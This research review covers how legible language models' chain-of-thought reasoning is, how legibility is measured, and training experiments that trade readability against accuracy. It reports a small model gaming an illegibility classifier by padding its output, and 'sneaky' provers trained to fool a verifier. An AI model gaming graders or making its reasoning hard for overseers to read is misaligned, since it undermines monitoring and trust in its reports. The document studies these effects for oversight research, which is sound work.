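R1 had seemed to be an exception among open models. Arun Jose gave it 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, without the multiple-choice options, and collected three attempts at each. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. Some of R1's reasoning was gibberish, including "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

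Jose had run R1 through a service that passes requests to hosting companies, in this case Targon. nostalgebraist had seen similar gibberish from badly configured servers, in final answers as well as in reasoning. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code and changed only the host, from Targon to Novita.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
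| Samples scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three Novita samples scored 5, and none scored higher. GPT-4o flagged those three for problems such as convoluted chemical names and repetitive explanations. Both hosts appear to have used the same 8-bit compressed version of the model, so compression alone does not explain the gap.

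Of the 60 original samples that scored 7 or more, 42 had wrong answers. The rerun shows that harder questions don't fully explain these errors. On questions where the three original samples averaged at least 7, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon and 48% of the time on Novita, so the gibberish came with a loss of ability. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with an official version.

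Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the original paper did not support some of its claims. Jose also said that it would have been better to test which hosts served the model properly, and that GPT-4o had inflated some scores for text that was legible but hard to follow.

Jose still defends part of the work. Illegible reasoning might help a model even if clearer reasoning would help it more, and Jose thinks other results in the paper show that it does help somewhat. For one of them, Jose sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although many individual questions showed a correlation, positive or negative. Jose also suspects, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen models depend less on the host. nostalgebraist replied that the rerun was meant to show only that the gibberish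 was no better than readable reasoning. Whether the gibberish was better than stopping early remains untested.

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects should appear whichever company runs the model. If gibberish appears with some hosts but not others, the serving software is the more likely cause. R1 is not the only model whose output varies by host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a benchmark in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got surprisingly different scores on the same mathematics competition depending on the host. Comparing a host's accuracy with the model's known scores would catch many of these faults before anyone interprets the reasoning. Legibility also depends on sampling settings. Jose noted that R1 produces less illegible text at a low temperature, which makes the choice of each token less random.

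### How researchers score legibility

Jose asks a language model to grade the text, which is practical for thousands of samples. Emmons and colleagues do the same with their 0-to-4 scale. But a model can grade text as poorly written when its subject is just difficult, as GPT-4o seems to have done with chemical notation. It can also miss a change in a word's meaning, as with "watchers", because the sentence is still grammatical. And a strong model may be able to follow text that a person couldn't.

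Human readers avoid that last problem, but liking reasoning is different from being able to check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to short problems in six formats. They kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Four of the formats show the main pattern.

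| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants most often said the subproblem format was best for locating errors, but it caused the most false alarms. In every format, they agreed only weakly about which step in a solution led most directly to the answer.

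The study provides little evidence about raw reasoning because GPT-5 wrote the solutions in requested formats, and they averaged fewer than four steps, far shorter than a typical chain of thought. The comparison between formats is also uneven because, for the factual questions (one of three problem sets), the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats. Some of the gap in locating errors may therefore come from the questions rather than the formats.

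In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested a larger group of 559 people on ten logic problems like those in law-school admission tests. Participants saw either the model's answer alone, its full reasoning followed by the answer, or a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. Those who saw summaries did about as well as those who saw only the answer. People in all three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, so a reader's feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether the text helped.

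Roytburg and colleagues' main measure is whether a weaker model can use the reasoning, rather than ratings or judges. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They cut each chain at many points, gave the part before each cut to a small model (Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini or Meta's Llama-3.2-1B) and had it continue to an answer.

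The resulting score, called first-order transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy across the cut-off points. If the model fails after reading 20% and 40% of a text but succeeds after 60%, 80% and 100%, it has succeeded at three of five points and scores 0.6. A second score measures whether the helpful information arrives evenly or in bursts. The table shows how six of the models rank, out of 12, on the first score.

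| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most efficient models write the least transferable reasoning. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transferability, but the rankings support this link only weakly. The two most accurate models ranked 11th and 9th for transferability, while the next two ranked 1st and 3rd. Calculated from the ranks of all 12 models, the correlation is about −0.17, which is too small to mean much with so few models.

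Length has a clearer effect, with a correlation of +0.68, because long chains of thought leave less for a small model to work out. The ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers corrected for length, so it doesn't reflect length alone. The order was also much the same when they used only the text before the right answer first appeared, which suggests that the small models were not mainly copying early answers.

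The researchers then asked small models to judge whether a chain of thought had reached the right answer. In mathematics, reasoning with high transfer utility was easier to check. When Phi-3-Mini flagged an answer as wrong, it was more often right for models with high transfer utility (the correlation was +0.90 for planted errors and +0.87 for natural ones). On the science questions, the relationship disappeared or reversed once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts, however clear the reasoning was.

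A model that skips steps it doesn't need to write out will score badly on transfer utility even if its English is perfect, so the measure is closer to what Emmons and colleagues call coverage than to legibility. The researchers calculated it only on problems that all the large models solved. This excludes the hardest problems, where Sullivan and Koller's account of drift would predict the most change in wording.

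### Is readable English the default?

If most models write readable English, it could be because outcome rewards leave the wording mostly intact, or because developers also train on readable text. Schoen has argued for the second explanation in forum exchanges with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist. The two sides disagree about whether the meanings of words will change substantially when a developer rewards answers and does nothing to keep the text readable. Both think o3's long repetitive loops serve no purpose, and neither claims that models invent a whole new language.

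Schoen thinks training for performance will make models' written reasoning harder to read, and compares the result to hasty private notes that only their writer can read. The main evidence is the reasoning of o3 during its capability training and of R1-Zero before DeepSeek intervened. On this view, very clean English in a heavily trained model's reasoning is a reason to suspect that the developer has trained on the reasoning text, deliberately or not.

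Claude may be an example. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised the reasoning text during reinforcement learning until it stopped with Claude 4.5. It still fine-tuned the newer models on reasoning from the older ones. The text can also affect rewards by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have let grading models see the chain of thought during some training runs.

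1a3orn and nostalgebraist see o3 as the outlier. They think a model's style largely comes from the text it learns from before reinforcement learning, and a model that starts out readable can stay that way. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, the odd words in their reasoning come from o3 and aren't independent evidence of drift. nostalgebraist adds that training on the reasoning text doesn't reliably make it more readable, since o3's reasoning became more repetitive when OpenAI fine-tuned it during safety training.

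nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's position seems impossible to refute, because odd reasoning counts in its favour while readable reasoning gets put down to hidden countermeasures. Schoen's answer is that outsiders usually don't know how a developer treated the text, so a readable model is no evidence either way. R1-Zero is more informative, since its problems appeared before the countermeasures did.

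Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree partly about labels. Fine-tuning on readable reasoning counts as a good starting point for nostalgebraist and as pressure on the text for Schoen, so Claude fits both accounts. Their predictions differ for a model that starts out readable and is then trained for a long time with rewards only for its answers. The closest published case is o3's capability training, during which the meanings of words shifted. This favours Schoen, but it is only one model, and OpenAI has not published the text it learned from beforehand. The readable open models would be good evidence for nostalgebraist if their developers had not rewarded particular wording, but at least DeepSeek rewarded consistent language in both R1 and V3.2.

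## Experiments that reward or penalise readability

DeepSeek rewarded its models for reasoning in one language, and also trained a model without that reward to see how the reward affected performance. 1a3orn, Sullivan and Koller all cite the result as a sign that making reasoning readable lowers performance.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

The reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. A 200-word English chain of thought in which ten words are Chinese scores 0.95. *DeepSeek-R1* describes adding this score directly to the other rewards for both reasoning and non-reasoning questions.

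If a right answer earns 1, a right answer with those ten Chinese words earns 1.95 in total, well above the 1.00 for a wrong answer in pure English. The language reward matters most when every attempt in a group is right, because GRPO then has little else to compare. With an outcome reward alone, the model would learn nothing from such a group. Suppose four right attempts have language scores of 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98. Each total is 0.01 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages for right and wrong answers to the question about pens.

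DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating examples prepared for R1, with and without the language consistency reward. The results are in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Over about 5,000 training steps, language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward did about as well on AIME, a mathematics competition, and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In the main paper, DeepSeek mentions only a slight loss of performance, which it accepted because people prefer readable text.

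This is limited evidence for a general trade-off of the kind Theorem 3 describes. DeepSeek tested one fairly small model on two benchmarks, and published training curves without estimating how much the results would vary between runs. The two versions also wrote only mildly different text. Judging by the scale of DeepSeek's chart, the model without the reward still wrote roughly 86% or more of its words in the target language.

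The reward also checks only which language each word belongs to, not whether the sentence makes sense. o3's "But vantage illusions parted" would get the full reward, while a clear English sentence containing 至少 would get less. Nor does the reward check whether the text is informative about the model's answer, which objectives based on mutual information are meant to reward. The ablation therefore gives a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by keeping to one language, but doesn't show how making the reasoning clearer would affect performance.

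### Reasoning in the reader's language

A stricter reward came with a much larger loss of accuracy. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason in the language of the question, using mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. An attempt scored −1 if its reasoning or answer contained any other language, even if the answer was right. When they removed this rule for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of responses entirely in the question's language fell from 99% to zero, and accuracy on the five training languages rose from 35.6% to 50.2%.

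But the model had switched to English rather than to gibberish or a private code, so an English-speaking overseer would have found its reasoning easier to read. On English questions, where both models wrote almost entirely in English, the model trained under the strict rule got 55.0% right and the one trained only for right answers got 55.4%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows less well.

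An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model supports this interpretation. It used a smaller language bonus, which made up only a tenth of the maximum reward.

| Language of the question | Responses entirely in that language, with the bonus | Accuracy without the bonus | Accuracy with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 91% | 66.1% | 47.0% |
| Thai | 90% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| French | 100% | 65.7% | 57.9% |
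| Portuguese | 99% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| Korean | 0% | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Accuracy fell in the four languages where the bonus changed the language the model used, but not in Korean, which the model never adopted. The starting model had answered entirely in Korean only about 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that hardly ever occurs.

Training models to reason in the language of the question can reduce the performance they lose by not reasoning in English. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly in one language at a time, across 11 languages. They rewarded some versions for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the question. On languages seen in training, the versions rewarded for English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher on average,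 depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Earlier studies, some of which did little or no training in the required language, had found losses of ten points or more.

Reasoning in the native language instead of English still lowered some scores by more than ten points, including the smallest Gemma model's scores on easy mathematics in several languages. Dobler and colleagues also used the native-language bonus only where the starting model already reasoned in that language at least 2.5% of the time, which probably left out some of the cases with the largest losses. Every version had a bonus for using a particular language, so the study can't show whether a model free to mix languages would do better than one rewarded for using English or the native language.

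The effect on accuracy also depends on how an experimenter enforces the language of the reasoning. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), rewarding the model during training for reasoning in the language of the question lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. Starting the finished model's reasoning with a few words in the right language lowered accuracy much less. With that prefix, the model kept to the language of the question in ten languages, with Swahili the exception, and still outperformed ordinary GRPO.

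Mixing languages may help a model reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed English into 77% of its responses to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems. Blocking every English word lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points. But on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Both tests blocked words that a finished model had learned to use, so part of the loss on MATH500 may come from making the model write text unfamiliar to it.

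Li, Xin and colleagues also looked at snapshots of a small model during training with an outcome reward. Language mixing increased as training went on. Within a group of attempts, the mixed ones were right more often than those in one language, so GRPO reinforced the mixing. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward for right answers can change the wording in ways some readers can't follow, though someone who reads both languages could follow nearly all of it. The result doesn't show that the foreign words caused the right answers, but some switches have a plausible use. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two.

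### Rewarding illegible text

The reverse experiment tests whether a model can reason well in text that people can't read. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* rewarded the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B for right answers and for reasoning that didn't look like ordinary mathematics or English. Training used GRPO on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps, or roughly a billion generated tokens.

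Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each chain of thought for mathematical content, quality of language and interpretability, and the experimenter converted the ratings into an illegibility score from 0 to 1. A normal factorization of a quadratic scored 0, a similar solution with most vowels removed scored 0.41, and random characters scored 1. A clear sentence about the weather also scored 0.41 because it contained no mathematics.

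The four main runs combined this score with correctness in different ways. The table shows the rewards for the extreme cases, assuming each attempt follows the required format.

| Attempt | Runs A and B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reasoning, right answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clear reasoning, wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Illegible reasoning, right answer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Illegible reasoning, wrong answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

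In runs A, B and C, gibberish followed by a wrong answer received three-fifths of the maximum reward. In run D, a wrong answer received no reward, so the model had to keep solving problems while it changed its style.

None of the runs produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful. In run A, the model fooled the classifier by writing a long stretch of nonsense followed by an ordinary solution. Run B used a stricter classifier, which picked out the lines that looked most like mathematics and rated only those. The model ended up producing much the same stream of "We using the" for every problem. Run C ended in incoherent strings of words. In run D, the model wrote normal mathematics and repeated its last line many times, which partly fooled the classifier.

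Even the longest runs with illegible reasoning never came close to the accuracy of very short runs with legible reasoning. Accuracy in runs B and C rose slowly, but the experimenter attributes most of this to the model getting better at answering without reasoning. These scores come from the training problems, which the longest runs went through about 40 times, so memorization would have favoured those runs.

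Ordinary language was therefore useful to this small model. Training can reinforce a private code only if the model happens to write one, and the code must also preserve the intermediate results that the model needs later. A model with a shallow grasp of English may never produce such a code. Of the four runs, Run D most closely resembles gradual drift, because stranger text earned more reward as long as the answer stayed right, but its mathematics remained ordinary.

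The experimenter warns that the model was weak, the training was small in scale and the search for good settings was incomplete. One commenter predicted that a model would have to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop illegible but useful reasoning. That is 15 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, a range that includes many current models. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that larger models trained in the same way tended to write less legibly, although the hosting fault found later makes its measurements uncertain. The experiment also doesn't rule out drift towards illegible reasoning that doesn't improve performance, because it tested only whether the model would develop a helpful code during training.

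### Fine-tuning on readable examples

Developers can also influence readability through the examples a model imitates. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions that gave a list of facts and asked which events happened at the same time. They paired the correct answers with four kinds of reasoning: R1's own text, summaries of it in under 100 words, explanations GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, and short correct derivations that a program built by extracting the relevant facts.

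They then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, and asked them to rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reasoning used for fine-tuning | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand | Accuracy of the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own text | 3.46 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four models |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
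| Program-built derivations | 4.84 | 2.31 | Among the lowest |

R1's text was the hardest to read and usually the best to learn from, with Qwen3-8B the exception. The correct program-built derivations gave some of the lowest accuracies, about as low as the deliberately wrong ones, so being correct and easy to follow was clearly not enough to make an example useful.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should optimize reasoning for performance alone and produce separate explanations for users. They see a chain of thought as a training signal and a working space for the model, and the text that works best for a model need not suit a person. In the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, R1 ranked high for transfer utility, which fits this view to some extent.

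The experiment doesn't isolate readability, though. R1 explores, checks and repeats itself, while the summaries had to be short, so a model that imitates R1 also learns to write more, which gives it more computation before it answers. A fairer test would compare clear and unclear examples of the same length and content. R1's ratings of about 3.4 out of 5 also suggest that its text is tiring to read but can still be followed.

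Better-designed training examples can sometimes avoid the trade-off. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a study of chess, fine-tuned a model to predict the best move directly and then applied reinforcement learning. This gave the strongest play, but the model's written reasoning was inconsistent with the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves instead led to comparable play and more stable training, and the reasoning matched the moves.

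Separate explanations would also be less useful to an overseer than to a user. An explanation written afterwards can be clear and still omit what determined the model's answer, just as the answer discussed earlier left out the professor's note.

Letting a model reason in any language doesn't guarantee a readable answer either. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two small reasoning models that could think in any language but had to answer in a specified one. On the hardest problems, one model kept to the required language less than 90% of the time for six of eight languages, and the other for seven.

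### Prover-verifier games

The idea that readability reduces accuracy is older than R1. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though still correct.

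The researchers showed solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, most of all on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. The time limit makes long solutions harder to judge even when they are clear, so the test measures length as well as legibility.

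To keep solutions checkable, the researchers set up a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", which estimates whether a solution is correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns most for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it.
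3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the next verifier's training.

A good verifier has to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones that look correct. With each round, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. Human contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human judgements of clarity.

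By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct. But the model trained only for right answers was even more accurate, and the researchers call this gap a legibility tax. Kim and Lee later reported accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for right answers.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the design of the reward. In the version that worked best, any solution that the verifier rated less convincing than its group's average scored −1, even if it was correct. A rule that put correctness first made training less stable. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing budget led to weak, unclear solutions, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

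Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the model's chain of thought from the proof it shows to others. Kim and Lee (2026) tried a version of this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the answers. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat.

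On a grade-school mathematics test, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with the translator. A single model trained in a game like OpenAI's scored 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and Kim and Lee found its text shorter and better structured. They did not test it with human readers. They note that their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its low score.

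Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" only in the sense that its answer matches the solver's. The translation can present a tidy argument that the solver never used, and the solver's own reasoning stays as hard to read as before. This may not matter for checking whether an answer is right, but the translation, like an explanation written afterwards, may not show what the solver was doing.

Developers who want to apply OpenAI's result also have to decide what to use as a verifier. Roytburg and colleagues tested open-source reward models, which developers use to score a model's outputs, and found that the reward models' scores did not track how useful a chain of thought was to a weaker model. A developer who wants reasoning that weaker models can follow would therefore probably have to reward that directly.

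### The experiments side by side

The effects in this table are relative to the other version or versions in the same experiment.

| Experiment | What changed | Model | Effect on readability | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Added a language-consistency reward | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Stayed in one language | Similar in mathematics, slightly worse in coding |
| Zhang and colleagues | Removed a strict reward for the question's language | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Switched to English | Accuracy rose from 35.6% to 50.2% |
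| Dobler and colleagues | Rewarded the question's language instead of English | Nine models, up to 8B | Reasoning mostly in the question's language | 1.3 to 4.1 points lower on average |
| Li, Xin and colleagues | Blocked English words on Chinese questions | QwQ-32B-Preview | No mixing | 5.6 points lower on MATH500, higher on Chinese exam problems |
| *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* | Rewarded illegible reasoning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gibberish, or ordinary reasoning with padding | Gibberish runs far below short legible runs |
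| Bhambri and colleagues | Fine-tuned on R1's text instead of clearer text | Four Llama and Qwen models, 1B to 8B | Examples rated hardest to follow | Highest accuracy for three of four models |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Rewarded only right answers | GPT-4 family | People checked solutions more slowly and less accurately | Highest accuracy, about 80% |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Also rewarded convincing a small verifier | GPT-4 family | As easy to check as the starting model's solutions | About 60% |
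| Kim and Lee | Added a separate translator | Llama-2-7b-chat | Shorter and better structured, with no human test | 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone |

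## Experiments that remove or alter the reasoning of a finished model

Researchers can also remove, shorten or rewrite a model's reasoning before it answers, without changing its weights. These tests need few resources because they involve no training, and they can show how much a model gains from writing before it answers. It is harder to tell from them whether the model benefits from the words being readable.

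### Switching the reasoning off

Many models have a setting, usually called "thinking", that turns the separate reasoning stage on or off. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, used it to test two models on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from ten past editions of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. GPT-5 got 98.8% right with thinking and 95.5% without it. Claude Opus 4 got 97.9% with thinking and 95.4% without it.

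The losses look small partly because both models were close to a perfect score. Without thinking, GPT-5's error rate almost quadrupled, from 1.2% to 4.5%. Thinking rarely made a model miss a question that it otherwise got right. GPT-5 answered 38 questions correctly only with thinking and 3 only without it, and for Claude the numbers were 33 and 7. Nearly all of Claude's benefit came from the logical reasoning questions, where thinking added 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 points in reading comprehension.

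The models could have seen these older tests during training, so Ku repeated the experiment on a 77-question test released after both models' training data ended. The losses were larger, at 5.2 points for GPT-5 (four questions) and 7.8 for Claude (six questions), but these are small numbers of questions. Ku argues against memorization because the models' scores with thinking were similar on the old and new tests. Without thinking, though, Claude got 95.4% on the old tests and 90.9% on the new one. Memorized answers would help most when a model can't work a question out, so the old tests may understate the loss from turning thinking off. But the difference between Claude's two scores amounts to only three or four questions on the new test and could be chance.

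Thinking can also lower a model's score. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) showed models offensive comments and asked them to list every kind of violation in each one, such as an insult or graphic violence. They scored the answers with macro F1. An F1 score is higher when a model finds more of the real violations and reports fewer false ones, and macro F1 averages it over all the categories, so rare violations count as much as common ones. DeepSeek-v3.1 had a macro F1 of 0.57 without thinking and 0.47 with it, and thinking made its replies take about seven times as long.

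The same model improved with thinking on a second task, which was to apply unusual rules stated in the prompt, such as one that allowed most insults in an esports chat. Dong and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning can lead a model away from its literal instructions, but that doesn't explain why thinking helped with the unusual rules. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of the three models that labelled the comments. If it labelled them without thinking, its answers in that mode would be more likely to match the labels. GLM-4.5 did not label any comments and lost less.

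| Task | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | GPT-5 | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| LSAT questions | Claude Opus 4 | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| Listing all violations (macro F1) | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Listing all violations (macro F1) | GLM-4.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Applying unusual rules (average F1) | DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Applying unusual rules (average F1) | GLM-4.5 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
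| Cybersecurity subtasks | Mistral Large 4 | 93 of 171 | 93 of 171 |
| Cybersecurity subtasks | alias3-max | 96 of 171 | 97 of 171 |

The cybersecurity results come from *CT0* (2026), which ran each model once in each mode. Other recent results are just as mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0, but lowered scores in several categories. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognizing palindromes with thinking on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on or off on tasks involving individual letters.

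An older review, *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024), found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. It covered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, and most of the models reasoned only when prompted to. On average, reasoning added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

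Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the benefit of written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Reasoning mainly helped the models carry out calculations, and they did even better when they wrote a formal plan and a separate program solved it. This fits the theory that written steps matter most when a problem needs many operations in sequence. These earlier models gained little or nothing on LSAT questions, so Ku's results suggest that reasoning now helps with a wider range of tasks.

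### Models that reason when told not to

Turning off a model's thinking doesn't stop it from reasoning in its reply. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Qwen3 model was told to divide 10 by ⅔ and give only the final answer. Its 84-token reply began, "To divide by a fraction, you multiply by its reciprocal". An experimenter who treats such a reply as an answer without reasoning will underestimate how much reasoning helps.

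Ariel and colleagues therefore measured the benefit in two ways, each time subtracting a model's accuracy when answering directly from its accuracy when told to think step by step. For a requested answer, they asked for only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

The two measurements gave very different results for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with thinking switched off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, it scored 2.7 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, it wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the problems. A second model checked a sample of 80 long answers from Qwen4-Max on two sets of mathematics problems and identified at least one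 step of reasoning in each.

A simple formula accounts for most of the gap. If long requested answers are as accurate as answers with full reasoning, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The model seemed to gain little from reasoning because it was already reasoning in most of the answers used for comparison.

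In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the models from reasoning in their direct answers. Even when the instructions forbade showing any working, 29 open models still gave long answers about a third of the time, although not all of these contained reasoning. Forcing models to answer directly, instead of only asking them to, reversed which of two models gained more from reasoning in about one pair in five. On the competition problems, each extra point of accuracy without reasoning was associated with a gain about 1.07 points larger when measured against forced answers, but only 0.03 points larger against requested ones.

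*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote some reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Models did this less on multiple-choice questions and least on yes-or-no questions. On open-ended questions, strict instructions raised the share of replies containing only an answer from almost zero to about 40%, averaged over five models, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

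The LSAT experiment may have the same problem. Ku's scores with thinking match those from a prompt that only asked, "What is the answer?" If the models got the same prompt with thinking off, they could still explain their choice before making it. The losses of 3.3 and 2.5 points would then show the effect of removing the separate reasoning stage, and removing all written reasoning could lower scores further.

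This problem will be harder to avoid with the newest models. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off. An experimenter can still ask these models for a direct answer, but can't force one unless the developer lets outsiders write the start of the model's reply.

### Cutting the reasoning short

An experimenter can also stop the reasoning partway and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic called this test early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their model had 175 billion parameters and wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, asked for the answer and checked whether it matched the one the model gave after its full reasoning.

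| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (civil-service logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Values in the last column are higher when cutting the reasoning changes the answer more often. On AQuA, the full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but improved accuracy by only about one point, because it led the model to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones. So if accuracy stays the same when the reasoning is removed, the model may still have been using it.

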